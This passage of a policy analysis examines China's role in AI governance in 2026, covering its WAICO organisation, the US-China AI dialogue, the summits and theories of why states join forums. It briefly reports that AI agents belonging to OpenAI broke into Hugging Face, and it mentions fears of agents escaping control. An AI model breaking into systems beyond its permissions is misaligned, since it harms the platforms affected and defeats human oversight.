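The number of founders is harder to judge. The organisation began with about as many countries as attended Bletchley, and less than a third as many as support the New Delhi declaration. Joining a treaty commits a government to more than supporting a declaration does, so a smaller number was to be expected. But more than 140 countries had co-sponsored China's UN resolution on capacity building in 2024, and over 100 of them did not become founders of its organisation. Many developing countries like what China says about AI, but they will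 not necessarily join a body in Shanghai at the first opportunity.

China can try to attract them with practical help, such as the 5,000 training places Xi has pledged. Chinese officials made no quantified offer of this kind in Paris.

### Where this leaves the United Nations

WAICO is independent of the UN, unlike the UN institution that China wanted governments to discuss in 2023. Its members do undertake to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres's attendance gave the signing some UN goodwill.

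WAICO is in some tension with China's complaints about exclusive groups, because it is itself a plurilateral initiative for now. In New Delhi, Guterres had warned that a small group of countries or private interests must not determine the future of AI. He was not talking about China in particular, but 29 states are also a small group. Beijing could answer that its organisation serves developing countries and that the Western-led forums have neglected them. That would defend WAICO's purpose, but it would not make the membership more universal.

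China still supports the UN's own process. The General Assembly scheduled the first two sessions of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Beijing had backed this dialogue at the Paris summit and again in its 2025 Action Plan. Its support places few constraints on China, because governments attend the dialogue to exchange views rather than to make binding rules for developers.

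The dialogue has weaknesses as a replacement for other forums. IAPS doubted how well it would work, because the United States rejects global governance of AI and UN agencies may struggle to keep up with the technology. The dialogue lets China address almost every government, but China needs another channel if it wants to discuss the most dangerous systems with the United States, which builds most of them.

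### A direct channel to Washington

China and the United States agreed in 2023 to hold a dialogue on AI, which led to one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. When Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to talk about AI again.

The first session took place on 20 September, at trade talks in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". It was the first only under that mechanism, because the two countries had already met in Geneva to discuss AI.

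Making AI part of the trade talks changed who speaks for China on the subject. The science ministry and the Foreign Ministry had done most of the work at the summits. A vice premier was in charge of the trade talks, where the same negotiators also handled tariffs, investment and the extension of a trade truce. This brings AI to the attention of senior officials, but it may also let a trade dispute delay discussions about safety.

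Bessent told CNBC that the two sides wanted to reach a shared understanding of the main dangers of AI, the Hong Kong outlet now財經 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. These included AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state actors, especially in cyberspace. The two sides also wanted an emergency line for AI safety incidents. One example came that July, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bessent blamed the company's management.

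Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House announced the same two things but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. It said the two sides had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua did not use it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other.

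### What happened in Shenzhen

Both governments appeared to want the November round. At the end of September a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to maintain exchanges through the dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 10 November Bessent set out plans for Shenzhen, where Trump was about to meet Xi at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would share methods for testing AI and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

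Agreeing to shared testing methods would be a notable step for China, which refused to sign in Seoul in May 2024. If Beijing worked on tests with Washington alone, that would strengthen the case that its objection in Seoul was to who would design the tests.

It is unclear whether this happened, or whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue at all. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which gives the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer communication on the security risks of AI, but mentions no new round and no testing agreement. Five days later, a caption to Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. In the article, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers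 must do before releasing a system. Officials may have met quietly alongside their leaders, but neither government's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions such a session.

Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person taking part, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told NBC that both sides favoured "minimum guardrails" for the technology but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

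Bessent's version would go well beyond the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also be remarkable coming nine months after both countries declined to endorse the REAIM text on military AI in A Coruña. But the Chinese account does not mention military decisions. It includes only a statement that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", words China had used in its Global AI Governance Initiative three years earlier. Until Beijing confirms the military part, it is safer to treat that part as Bessent's description of what Xi accepted.

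The two countries were also openly competing at the time of the talks. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese users can rent in overseas data centres. The day after the meeting, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) thought it would be easier for the two sides to show results in farm trade than in AI or chips. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

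### Replacing the summits or adding to them

China may be replacing other countries' forums with its own. The level of its representatives in 2026 gives this some support.

| Forum in 2026 | Leading Chinese representative | Is the United States in it? | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi summit, February | Chen Jiachang, vice minister | Yes | A non-binding declaration that 90 countries now support |
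| WAICO, July | Wang Yi, foreign minister | No | A treaty and a headquarters in Shanghai |
| AI dialogue with the United States, September | He Lifeng, vice premier | Yes | An agreed channel for incidents and plans for another round |

China sent the least senior of these officials to the summit another country organised. But rank is an imperfect guide to priorities. A foreign minister would normally sign a treaty of this importance, and He Lifeng was in New York for the trade talks anyway. The New Delhi summit also coincided with Lunar New Year, which makes China's choice of delegate harder to interpret.

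A better reason to think WAICO could replace other countries' summits for China is that it gives China influence it lacked as a guest. Summit hosts left China out of the leaders' sessions at Bletchley and in Seoul, and wrote texts without its main demands. China hosts WAICO in Shanghai, and the founding agreement includes its wording. If other governments begin to treat WAICO as the natural place to discuss AI and development, China will have less reason to negotiate the wording of other countries' declarations.

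Most of the record better fits the other reading, that Beijing uses all the forums at once. In 2025 China promoted a UN dialogue and proposed WAICO at the same conference. In 2026 it endorsed India's declaration while WAICO was still taking shape, and after founding WAICO it opened a formal channel with Washington. Even Chen's speech in New Delhi combined the two approaches by inviting people at an Indian summit to a Chinese conference.

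The forums also serve different purposes. WAICO can train officials and bring developing countries together, but without the United States or most of the G7 it cannot settle how to test the most advanced systems or how to respond if one escapes control. The line to Washington might help in such an emergency, but it doesn't help China win support elsewhere. China can reach nearly every government at the UN, but discussions there are slow and general.

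China now has fewer uses for the summits than it did in 2023, but they are still one of the few places where its officials can meet the governments of Europe, Japan and South Korea, the American delegation, and the heads of the leading AI companies in the same week. China can also take part with little commitment, by sending a vice minister and signing a text that requires nothing of it.

Some observers doubt that even this matters much. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Perrigo that companies build frontier systems only in the United States and "a little bit in China", so nothing forces those two countries to coordinate with the rest of the world. On that view, the bilateral dialogue is the one that matters, and WAICO and the summits are mainly contests for support. Beijing does not seem to agree entirely, since it wrote a treaty with 28 other states.

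China's signature in New Delhi cannot show how it will treat other countries' AI summits now that it leads its own organisation, because that summit took place five months before the signing in Shanghai. No AI summit has been held since, and Switzerland is due to host the next one. If China again sends a vice minister, without a holiday or a rivalry with the host to explain the choice, its low profile in New Delhi will look more like a policy. If it sends a vice premier with invitations to join WAICO, that would suggest Beijing still finds other countries' summits useful, partly for recruiting members to its own organisation.

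## Does the fear of exclusion explain why China takes part?

By the end of 2026 China had its own AI organisation and a direct channel to Washington, but it had also taken part in all four AI summits that other governments hosted. The exclusion argument, which is the usual explanation for this, depends on several claims, any of which could be false:

1. Groups of invited states are making important rules and norms for AI.
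2. Many of these groups leave China out.
3. While China is absent, the members can set terms that bind or disadvantage it.
4. Signing a non-binding text costs China little.
5. China therefore joins wherever it can.

Singer and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument in their Carnegie study of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. They write that for the Communist Party's leaders, CnAISDA is "a passport to important conversations" about AI.

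The Chinese scholars Li and Li (2024) wrote in *Can't leave China out of AI*, a China Daily opinion article, that China "must not be excluded" from setting global norms. Officials complain about exclusion too. In June 2026 Zhao Haibing, a vice chair of China's main economic planning agency, criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches" to developing technology, according to Quartz.

But Beijing might complain about exclusion to appeal to the many other governments that are also left out, rather than out of fear. Li and Li also undercut their own demand by explaining China's absence from recent AI coalitions as a deliberate choice to keep its distance from "Global West-centric efforts" to set norms.

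### The groups that leave China out

Most countries are outside the main groups. A UN advisory body counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles on AI, but Natorski observes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant international work. China differs from the other outsiders in the size of its AI industry. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel estimated that China had about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and the United States roughly 75% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

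Two of the groups, the G7 and the OECD, existed long before they took up AI. The G7 began its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and agreed on principles and a code of conduct for AI developers by the end of October, just before Bletchley. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted its AI principles in 2019. It later absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada, France and other governments had founded in 2020. China belongs to none of these bodies.

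The OECD principles are the best example of other countries setting terms for AI without China. The G20, which includes China, adopted principles in June 2019 that drew on the OECD's, so Beijing accepted language from a body in which it had no vote. But those principles are not binding, and it is hard to identify any harm they did to China.

China is not a G7 member, so leaving it out did not require a decision about AI, but the host of a summit can invite guests. For the summit in Évian on 15–17 June 2026, France invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries, along with the heads of several AI companies. It did not invite China, though President Emmanuel Macron telephoned Xi Jinping beforehand. Quartz reports that the G7 governments debated limiting access to American AI systems to trusted allies. During the summit, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for a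 global AI organisation that any country could join.

The G7 leaders at Évian also left the Hiroshima process out of their texts, as Tanner and colleagues point out, although the G7 had begun it three years earlier and officials had updated its reporting system for companies in May. This omission weakens the claim that such groups are making the important rules.

Exclusion from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is more serious for China, because the network's members work on testing frontier models and Chinese companies build such models. Li and Li list the ten countries that agreed with the EU in Seoul to form the network. They are the same ten that joined the EU in Sunak's testing agreement at Bletchley. Kenya had joined by the time of the first meeting, so the organisers were willing to admit poorer countries, but it is unclear whether they would have admitted China.

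The American supply-chain pacts are the most openly directed against China. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel to secure supplies of semiconductors, critical minerals and AI. Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany and Kazakhstan, joined in June 2026, and Italy joined in July, for a total of 25. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and the State Department has offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed up shipments among them.

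A larger group of 35 countries, including the United States, signed a separate statement in June. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, favours "trusted collaboration" on everything from minerals and energy to chip manufacturing. In November, the United States and nine Pax Silica partners signed a declaration in San Francisco, which Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes as a plan to ring-fence critical minerals, chip design and energy networks.

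China's official science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, made a familiar objection in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), calling the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is politicising and blockading the supply chain. A day earlier, its *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) had described the plan more neutrally, as closer coordination on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply-chain security.

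| Group | Why China is outside | What the members produce | Could China get in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 and its Hiroshima process | It is not a G7 member | Principles and a code of conduct for developers | Only as a guest |
| OECD and its AI partnership | It is not an OECD member | Principles, data and reporting by companies | Only if the members agreed |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Unclear; it had no institute when the network first met | Shared methods for testing models | Possibly |
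| Pax Silica | The United States wants partners to rely less on rivals | Investment and supply-chain coordination | No |

China is outside many plurilateral AI groups, but exclusion from some harms it more than exclusion from others. Pax Silica could do China the most material harm, by steering minerals, chips and investment away from it. China cannot solve that problem by attending a summit or signing a declaration. The meetings that do invite China mostly produce texts it could ignore without much loss.

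### The American letter to countries in both camps

In August 2026 Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, that the US State Department had drafted a letter asking the signatories of the June statement to choose sides. American officials wrote that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with those of the United States.

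The draft did not mention China or WAICO, which was then a month old. But an American official told Reuters that a country could not credibly be a trusted partner while joining "an initiative designed by China".

There is no public evidence that Washington has sent the letter. Reuters could not establish when officials meant to send it or whether they would change it first, and the State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". The letter was still unsent in mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). In the most recent account, a 9 November column in The Astana Times titled *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, Alekeyev (2026) wrote that the letter had not gone out and might still be reworded, though he may have been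 repeating the August reports.

News of the draft did not visibly deter countries from joining WAICO. It had grown from 29 members to 38 by mid-August, according to a South China Morning Post count cited by ChinaTechNews.com. Kazakhstan, the only country known to belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica, remained in both that autumn.

bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* found both Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan disinclined to do as Washington wanted. On 18 August, days after the report, Kazakh and Chinese scientists agreed to develop an AI platform for research together.

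RUSI contributor Assel Bitabar writes that Kazakhstan needs technology from both the United States and China and wants a say in the rules. Its two national supercomputers run on American Nvidia chips, and the first opened late because the government had to wait for an American export licence, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. It also built a national language model with the Chinese company 01.AI. The fear of exclusion explains Kazakhstan's conduct well, because either supplier could set back its plans by withdrawing. China has less to lose from being left out, because it builds its own models and, increasingly, its own chips.

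The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that it opposed politicising trade and technology. Qi and Yin (2026), in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, a report in Global Times, cited observers who called the American demand coercive. (Beijing was considering restrictions of its own at the time, on foreign access to some of the leading Chinese models.)

The draft and the pacts give Beijing a good reason to worry about exclusion now, but they cannot explain its earlier decisions. The United States launched Pax Silica two years after Bletchley and ten months after the Paris summit, and New Delhi is the only AI summit that came later.

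It is also unclear how much China is missing. At a Brookings Institution discussion in July 2026, several participants asked what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public framework or roadmap. Tanner and colleagues' summary of the discussion does not name the speakers. Many Pax Silica signatories were themselves seeking reassurance that the United States would let them keep using its most advanced models.

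### Why a state might join a group it did not want

Kal Raustiala and David Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) examined a field in which several international institutions overlapped and none had authority over the rest. AI governance is now much the same, with the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the AI summits all addressing similar issues.

When institutions overlap, governments can go forum shopping, taking an issue to whichever institution suits them best. In *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (2007), Marc Busch studied countries that could bring a complaint either to the WTO or to a regional body such as the one under the North American Free Trade Agreement. Busch argued that they considered both which judges were friendliest and where a ruling would be most useful as a precedent, since a WTO ruling affects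 more trading partners than a regional one.

Forum shopping can explain why China prefers the UN, where adopted wording carries weight with nearly every government, but not why China also goes to forums it likes less. Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) is the most useful work on that question. Gruber argued that when a few powerful states can go ahead without the others, the others lose the option of keeping things as they were. They may then join an institution they would have preferred not to exist, because staying outside has become worse than joining. For example, after the United States and Canada agreed on free trade, Mexico risked losing trade and investment to Canada if it did not join them.

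This is the general form of the exclusion argument, which holds only if the insiders' agreement hurts the outsiders. A free-trade area hurts them by diverting trade, but the Bletchley Declaration would not have diverted anything from China if its delegation had stayed at home.

A state can also join a group early to shape it or slow it down. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that governments can often cooperate more deeply if they start with a few committed members and admit the more reluctant ones later, because reluctant members who join at the start can weaken the terms. Japan made a similar case in 2023, when it wanted the G7 to reach a consensus before including China. For the same reason, a reluctant state should want to join before the committed members settle the terms. China may have seen Bletchley this way, but no public document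 shows it asking for weaker wording there.

Dissatisfied states can also move an issue to a different institution or create a new one, as Julia Morse and Robert Keohane described in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). China created a new one with WAICO. Together, these theories can account for a state that joins, stays away, goes elsewhere or builds its own forum, but predicting which of these China will do requires knowing how much it would lose by being absent.

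The exclusion argument is weakest at explaining why China signs. If a government loses little by signing a non-binding text, it should also lose little by refusing. Proponents can reply that the benefit comes from attending, because officials meet their counterparts, hear what others are planning and stay on the invitation list. That is a good reason to attend, but it would be a reason to sign only if hosts stopped inviting governments that refused, and France still invited governments that had refused to sign in Seoul.

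### What the Carnegie study found about motives

The strongest direct evidence for the exclusion argument concerns CnAISDA rather than a summit. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. They concluded that the government's backing for the association "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". Elsewhere they write more cautiously that the party's support "may stem in large part" from such aspirations rather than from deeply held concerns about safety, which leaves open whether those aspirations are the main motive.

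The order of events supports their conclusion. According to Singer and colleagues, China showed no immediate sign of founding an institute until June 2024, when several Chinese participants at a conference in Beijing responded warmly to the idea. This was a month after ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to form their network. In September a Chinese researcher, Zeng Yi, presented a slide at the UN naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The launch in Paris came three months after the foreign institutes first met, without China.

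The design of CnAISDA, which represents China abroad but does not test models, also fits the fear-of-exclusion explanation. A government that mainly wanted to be included among the safety institutes could reasonably have built something like it, whereas one that mainly wanted to make Chinese AI safer would probably have started with testing. This evidence has the advantage of not relying on anyone's account of what Chinese leaders were thinking.

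In interviews, people close to CnAISDA can describe who lobbied for it, which groups competed and what arguments they used, but they know less about why senior leaders agreed to it. Many of those who built CnAISDA were keen to join the international discussion, and they may assume that the leadership wanted the same thing. Party documents record the priorities that leaders want officials to follow, but rarely explain a particular diplomatic decision.

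Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government had backed the association, though they suggest it might have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. Without knowing who backed it, it is hard to be confident about why. The study also includes evidence of real concern. The official summary of an April 2025 Politburo session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges".

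"Aspirations for global participation" is also a broader idea than fear of exclusion, since a government might want to participate because it is ambitious or has something to offer. "Passport" does suggest a barrier that China had to get past, and there was one for the safety institutes. But Singer and colleagues did not study why China attended each summit or signed its text, so their finding may not apply to those decisions.

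### Does the argument fit each case?

If fear of exclusion drives China's conduct, China should try hardest where there is a real risk that others will leave it out, and it should rarely turn down a chance to stay involved that requires little of it.

| Occasion | Was China at risk of being left out? | What it did | Does the fear of exclusion fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes | Attended and signed | Yes |
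| Seoul ministers' meeting, 2024 | It was already out of the leaders' session | Attended but did not sign | Only the attendance |
| REAIM in Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026) | No sign of it | Did not endorse either text | No |
| CnAISDA, 2025 | Yes | Created a counterpart to foreign institutes | Yes |
| Paris, 2025 | No | Sent a vice premier and signed | It adds little |
| New Delhi, 2026 | No sign of it | Sent a vice minister and signed | Partly |

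Fear of exclusion explains China's participation at Bletchley well. China took part even though its invitation was disputed and it was admitted to only part of the summit. A government less concerned about being excluded might have insisted on full admission or stayed at home. However, Beijing's delay in naming its delegation suggests less anxiety about being left out.

CnAISDA fits the fear of exclusion even better, because China faced a particular closed group and created the kind of body that the group's members had. China already had some technical contact abroad. Singer and colleagues note that Britain's institute had approached Chinese organisations, and that Singapore had worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on finding weaknesses in models. But the same academy is on an American trade blacklist, which makes cooperation with the United States harder. Chinese institutions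 also looked for testing partners outside the group. In July 2026 another CnAISDA member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models at a UN-organised summit in Geneva.

Fear of exclusion may have been one reason China went to the Paris summit, but it does not explain why Beijing sent someone so senior. Nobody was trying to keep China out, France wanted it there, and a vice minister would have been enough to represent it.

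Seoul is the most difficult case for this explanation. Of all the summit texts, the ministers' statement, with its planned thresholds and testing guidelines, was the most likely to contain the beginnings of rules that a China afraid of exclusion would not leave to others. China attended and could have signed with little downside, but it did not sign, leaving 27 other countries and the EU to carry on with the plan.

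In the National University of Singapore brief, Kong explained China's refusal to sign by saying that China thought the framework excluded its perspective. Others use exclusion to explain why China joins. Both explanations may be right about the occasions they address, but then something else must determine whether China joins or refuses.

Fear of exclusion also does not easily explain why China declined to endorse two REAIM texts, since it had the same opportunity to support them as the other participants.

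In New Delhi, China sent a vice minister and signed an undemanding text, which was roughly the minimum needed to remain involved. That fits one half of the exclusion argument. The other half is that China wants to preserve its influence, and one might have expected a government with that aim to do more while American officials were courting the same developing countries. The holiday and China's relations with India may explain the low profile, but neither has much to do with exclusion.

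### Equal standing, and whether the argument can still fail

The fear of exclusion can still explain China's participation if China joins only where it has equal standing with the other major powers. This condition would account for its signature in Paris, where the host received China's vice premier as an honoured guest, and for its refusal in Seoul, where the hosts had left China out of the leaders' session.

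The condition does not fit Bletchley, where China signed even though Britain kept it out of Sunak's meeting and off the list of participants. A defender could answer that Beijing learned from this and would not accept such treatment again. The revised argument would then fit all four AI summits. It still would not fit the REAIM series, because China had much the same standing at the first two meetings but endorsed only the first text. A defender would need another exception, for military secrecy.

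Each of these additions is plausible, but each was made to explain a decision China had already made. If "equal standing" can mean whatever China was given when it signed and whatever it lacked when it refused, no future decision could count against the argument. Testing the argument requires defining the term in advance. One workable definition would be that the host admits China to every session open to the United States, sends both governments the draft at the same time and lists both as participants.

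The revised argument would fail if China accepted a summit text after the hosts had denied it such treatment, as it did at Bletchley, or rejected an undemanding text after receiving that treatment. The Swiss summit will be the next chance to test this.

An offer of full membership in the safety institutes' network would be a harder test. If China refused, Li and Li's claim that it prefers to keep its distance would become more convincing. If it accepted even though members had to share test results on their own companies' models, the ease of signing could no longer explain its decision, and the case that it really fears exclusion would be much stronger.

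## Which other motives fit the record?

Fear of exclusion does not explain all of China's decisions. Observers have suggested four other motives: concern about the dangers of AI, a wish to lead the Global South, resistance to American technology controls, and the chance to look responsible beside Washington. A government can have several of these at once, so telling them apart requires finding meetings where different motives would have led China to act differently.

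### Concern about AI risk

Some of China's leading scientists are clearly worried about advanced AI. In 2021 Gao Wen, a Peking University dean who had led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. Gao and his colleagues wrote that without countermeasures the default result would "inevitably be catastrophic", according to Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, two of the Tsinghua scholars behind CnAISDA, co-wrote the paper on extreme risks that came out just before Bletchley. They and their co-authors asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

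Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records. Zeng also signed a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI, an American group that campaigns on this danger, quotes the warning about extinction that Zeng gave the UN Security Council.

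These scientists do not decide Chinese policy, but some of their language has reached the people who do. In 2021 an expert committee at the science ministry, chaired by Xue, called for AI that is "always under human control". Two years later the phrase appeared in Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, which the same ministry helped draft.

The party leadership called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" at the Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and officials use it for anything from preventing disasters to censoring chatbots. Sheehan thinks the leaders had large-scale disasters in mind, because the clause comes after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while AI-generated content has a separate section. *How China Sees AI Safety*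 (2025), from China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese political language, disputes that Chinese and Western ideas are converging and argues that they differ in fundamental ways.

That September, a committee under the internet regulator gave more detail in a non-binding safety framework. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) reports that the committee did not rule out that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The committee also listed the risk that AI could unsettle the "traditional social order", including ideas about work and having children. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, October 2025) finds growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models in a new Chinese plan for technical standards.

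Xi's own remarks are harder to interpret. In April 2025 he spoke of "unprecedented risks" at the Politburo's second study session on AI. Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), reports that he called for technology monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, but most of it concerns self-reliance, chips, research, data and industry. Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* disagreed about the session. Scott Singer considered it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far, while Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed. The summary did not mention language models or human-level AI, and the invited lecturer specialised in computer vision. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, noted that Xi's wording resembled the documents that CnAISDA had circulated in Paris two months earlier.

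In his speech at the World AI Conference that July, *Full text*, Xi (2026) went further and asked for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, called this his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically. But she wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech that she was unsure whether he meant systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. A party journal had just published an essay that treated control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power.

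The main objection is that Beijing puts growth first at home. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." In 2023 regulators made their final rules on generative AI less restrictive than the draft, and in 2026 they still required relatively little of the companies that build the underlying models. This limits how strong the concern can be but does not show that there is none. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, suggests that the danger seemed remote while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that they are approaching the frontier, a serious accident could begin in a Chinese laboratory.

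China's record at the summits is a bigger problem for this explanation. In Seoul, China refused to sign the summit text that dealt most fully with dangerous capabilities, but it signed the much thinner texts in Paris and New Delhi. Two months after Seoul, its leaders called for an oversight system of their own. They may well be worried about AI and still not want foreign institutes to help decide which Chinese models are dangerous. If so, concern about risk gives China a reason to attend and listen, but does not reliably predict what it will sign.

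### Leading the Global South

Chinese officials cite this motive most readily. Xi described WAICO as a move to "answer the call of the Global South" and warned against "new historical injustice" in AI. He promised training places, AI cooperation centres with six groupings (including the African Union and the Arab League), and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

The month before, China's State Council Information Office had published a white paper on world order, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026). It contains only a short passage on AI but explains where AI fits in Beijing's plans. China wants developing countries to have more say in the UN, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and regards AI as a field where governments have yet to settle the rules. It says it "will always be a member of the Global South". By its count, the Global South produces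 more than 60% of the world's output, measured by purchasing power, a figure that presumably includes China's own large share. The government wants to reform existing institutions, not replace them, which helps explain why it could start WAICO while still praising the UN.

Outside analysts take the ambition seriously. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) says the message appeals to countries with genuine grievances about who runs international institutions. But it found no major new money in the white paper, and concluded that China sought to influence how others think about sovereignty, development and security. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative. Guests usually praise the host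 at a founding ceremony, but the remark supports Beijing's claim that its policy has been consistent.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank critical of Beijing, sees the policy very differently. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), published on its commentary site, The Strategist, calls the effort "largely self-serving", a way for China to catch up technologically and export illiberal values. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, says there that China wants foreign models, talent and chips because it still needs them. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to DigiChina, expects WAICO to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI products. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) adds that a Chinese language model might censor material wherever people use it, for example on the right to protest.

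China would reply that developing countries can judge their own interests. They do get something from the arrangement, and the United States also promotes its own AI products to them. The critics agree that China wants to lead, but dispute whether its leadership is good for the countries that follow it. China would attend many of the same meetings whether it was seeking markets or justice for poor countries, so its attendance at the summits can't settle that argument.

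Developing countries have not simply sided with Beijing either. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) studied 327 policy documents from four international groupings and found that their members refuse to choose between the great powers. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, for instance, works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time. A government hoping to lead such countries has to keep competing for their attention.

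The New Delhi summit fits this explanation poorly, because China made little effort there while American officials courted the audience China wanted. China's rivalry with India may partly support the explanation, since India also wants to speak for the Global South and Beijing had little reason to help it. If so, however, China wants to lead these countries in settings it controls and will be less interested in other governments' summits.

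### American technology controls

China refers to American chip restrictions in nearly everything it publishes on AI governance, usually without naming the United States. Its 2023 Initiative opposed technological barriers. In the 2026 white paper, the government accuses "some countries" of starting "tech wars", building "small yards with high walls" and having "overstretched the concept of national security" to hold others back. The "small yards" phrase mocks American officials' description of their own chip policy as a small yard with a high fence. Xi repeated the complaint about national security in Shanghai, and PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* connected it to the American-led restrictions. The Strategist considered the complaint hypocritical because China's government uses trade, data and rare earths for its own security ends.

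The complaint even appears in Chinese writing about safety. The September 2024 framework that considered AI competing with humans for control also listed other states' "malicious" blocking of the AI supply chain as a risk. Western safety researchers would not normally list those risks together. Their inclusion in one framework suggests that Chinese officials do not treat chips as a separate subject that diplomats can leave out of safety talks.

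The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. They want later talks to keep export controls off the agenda.

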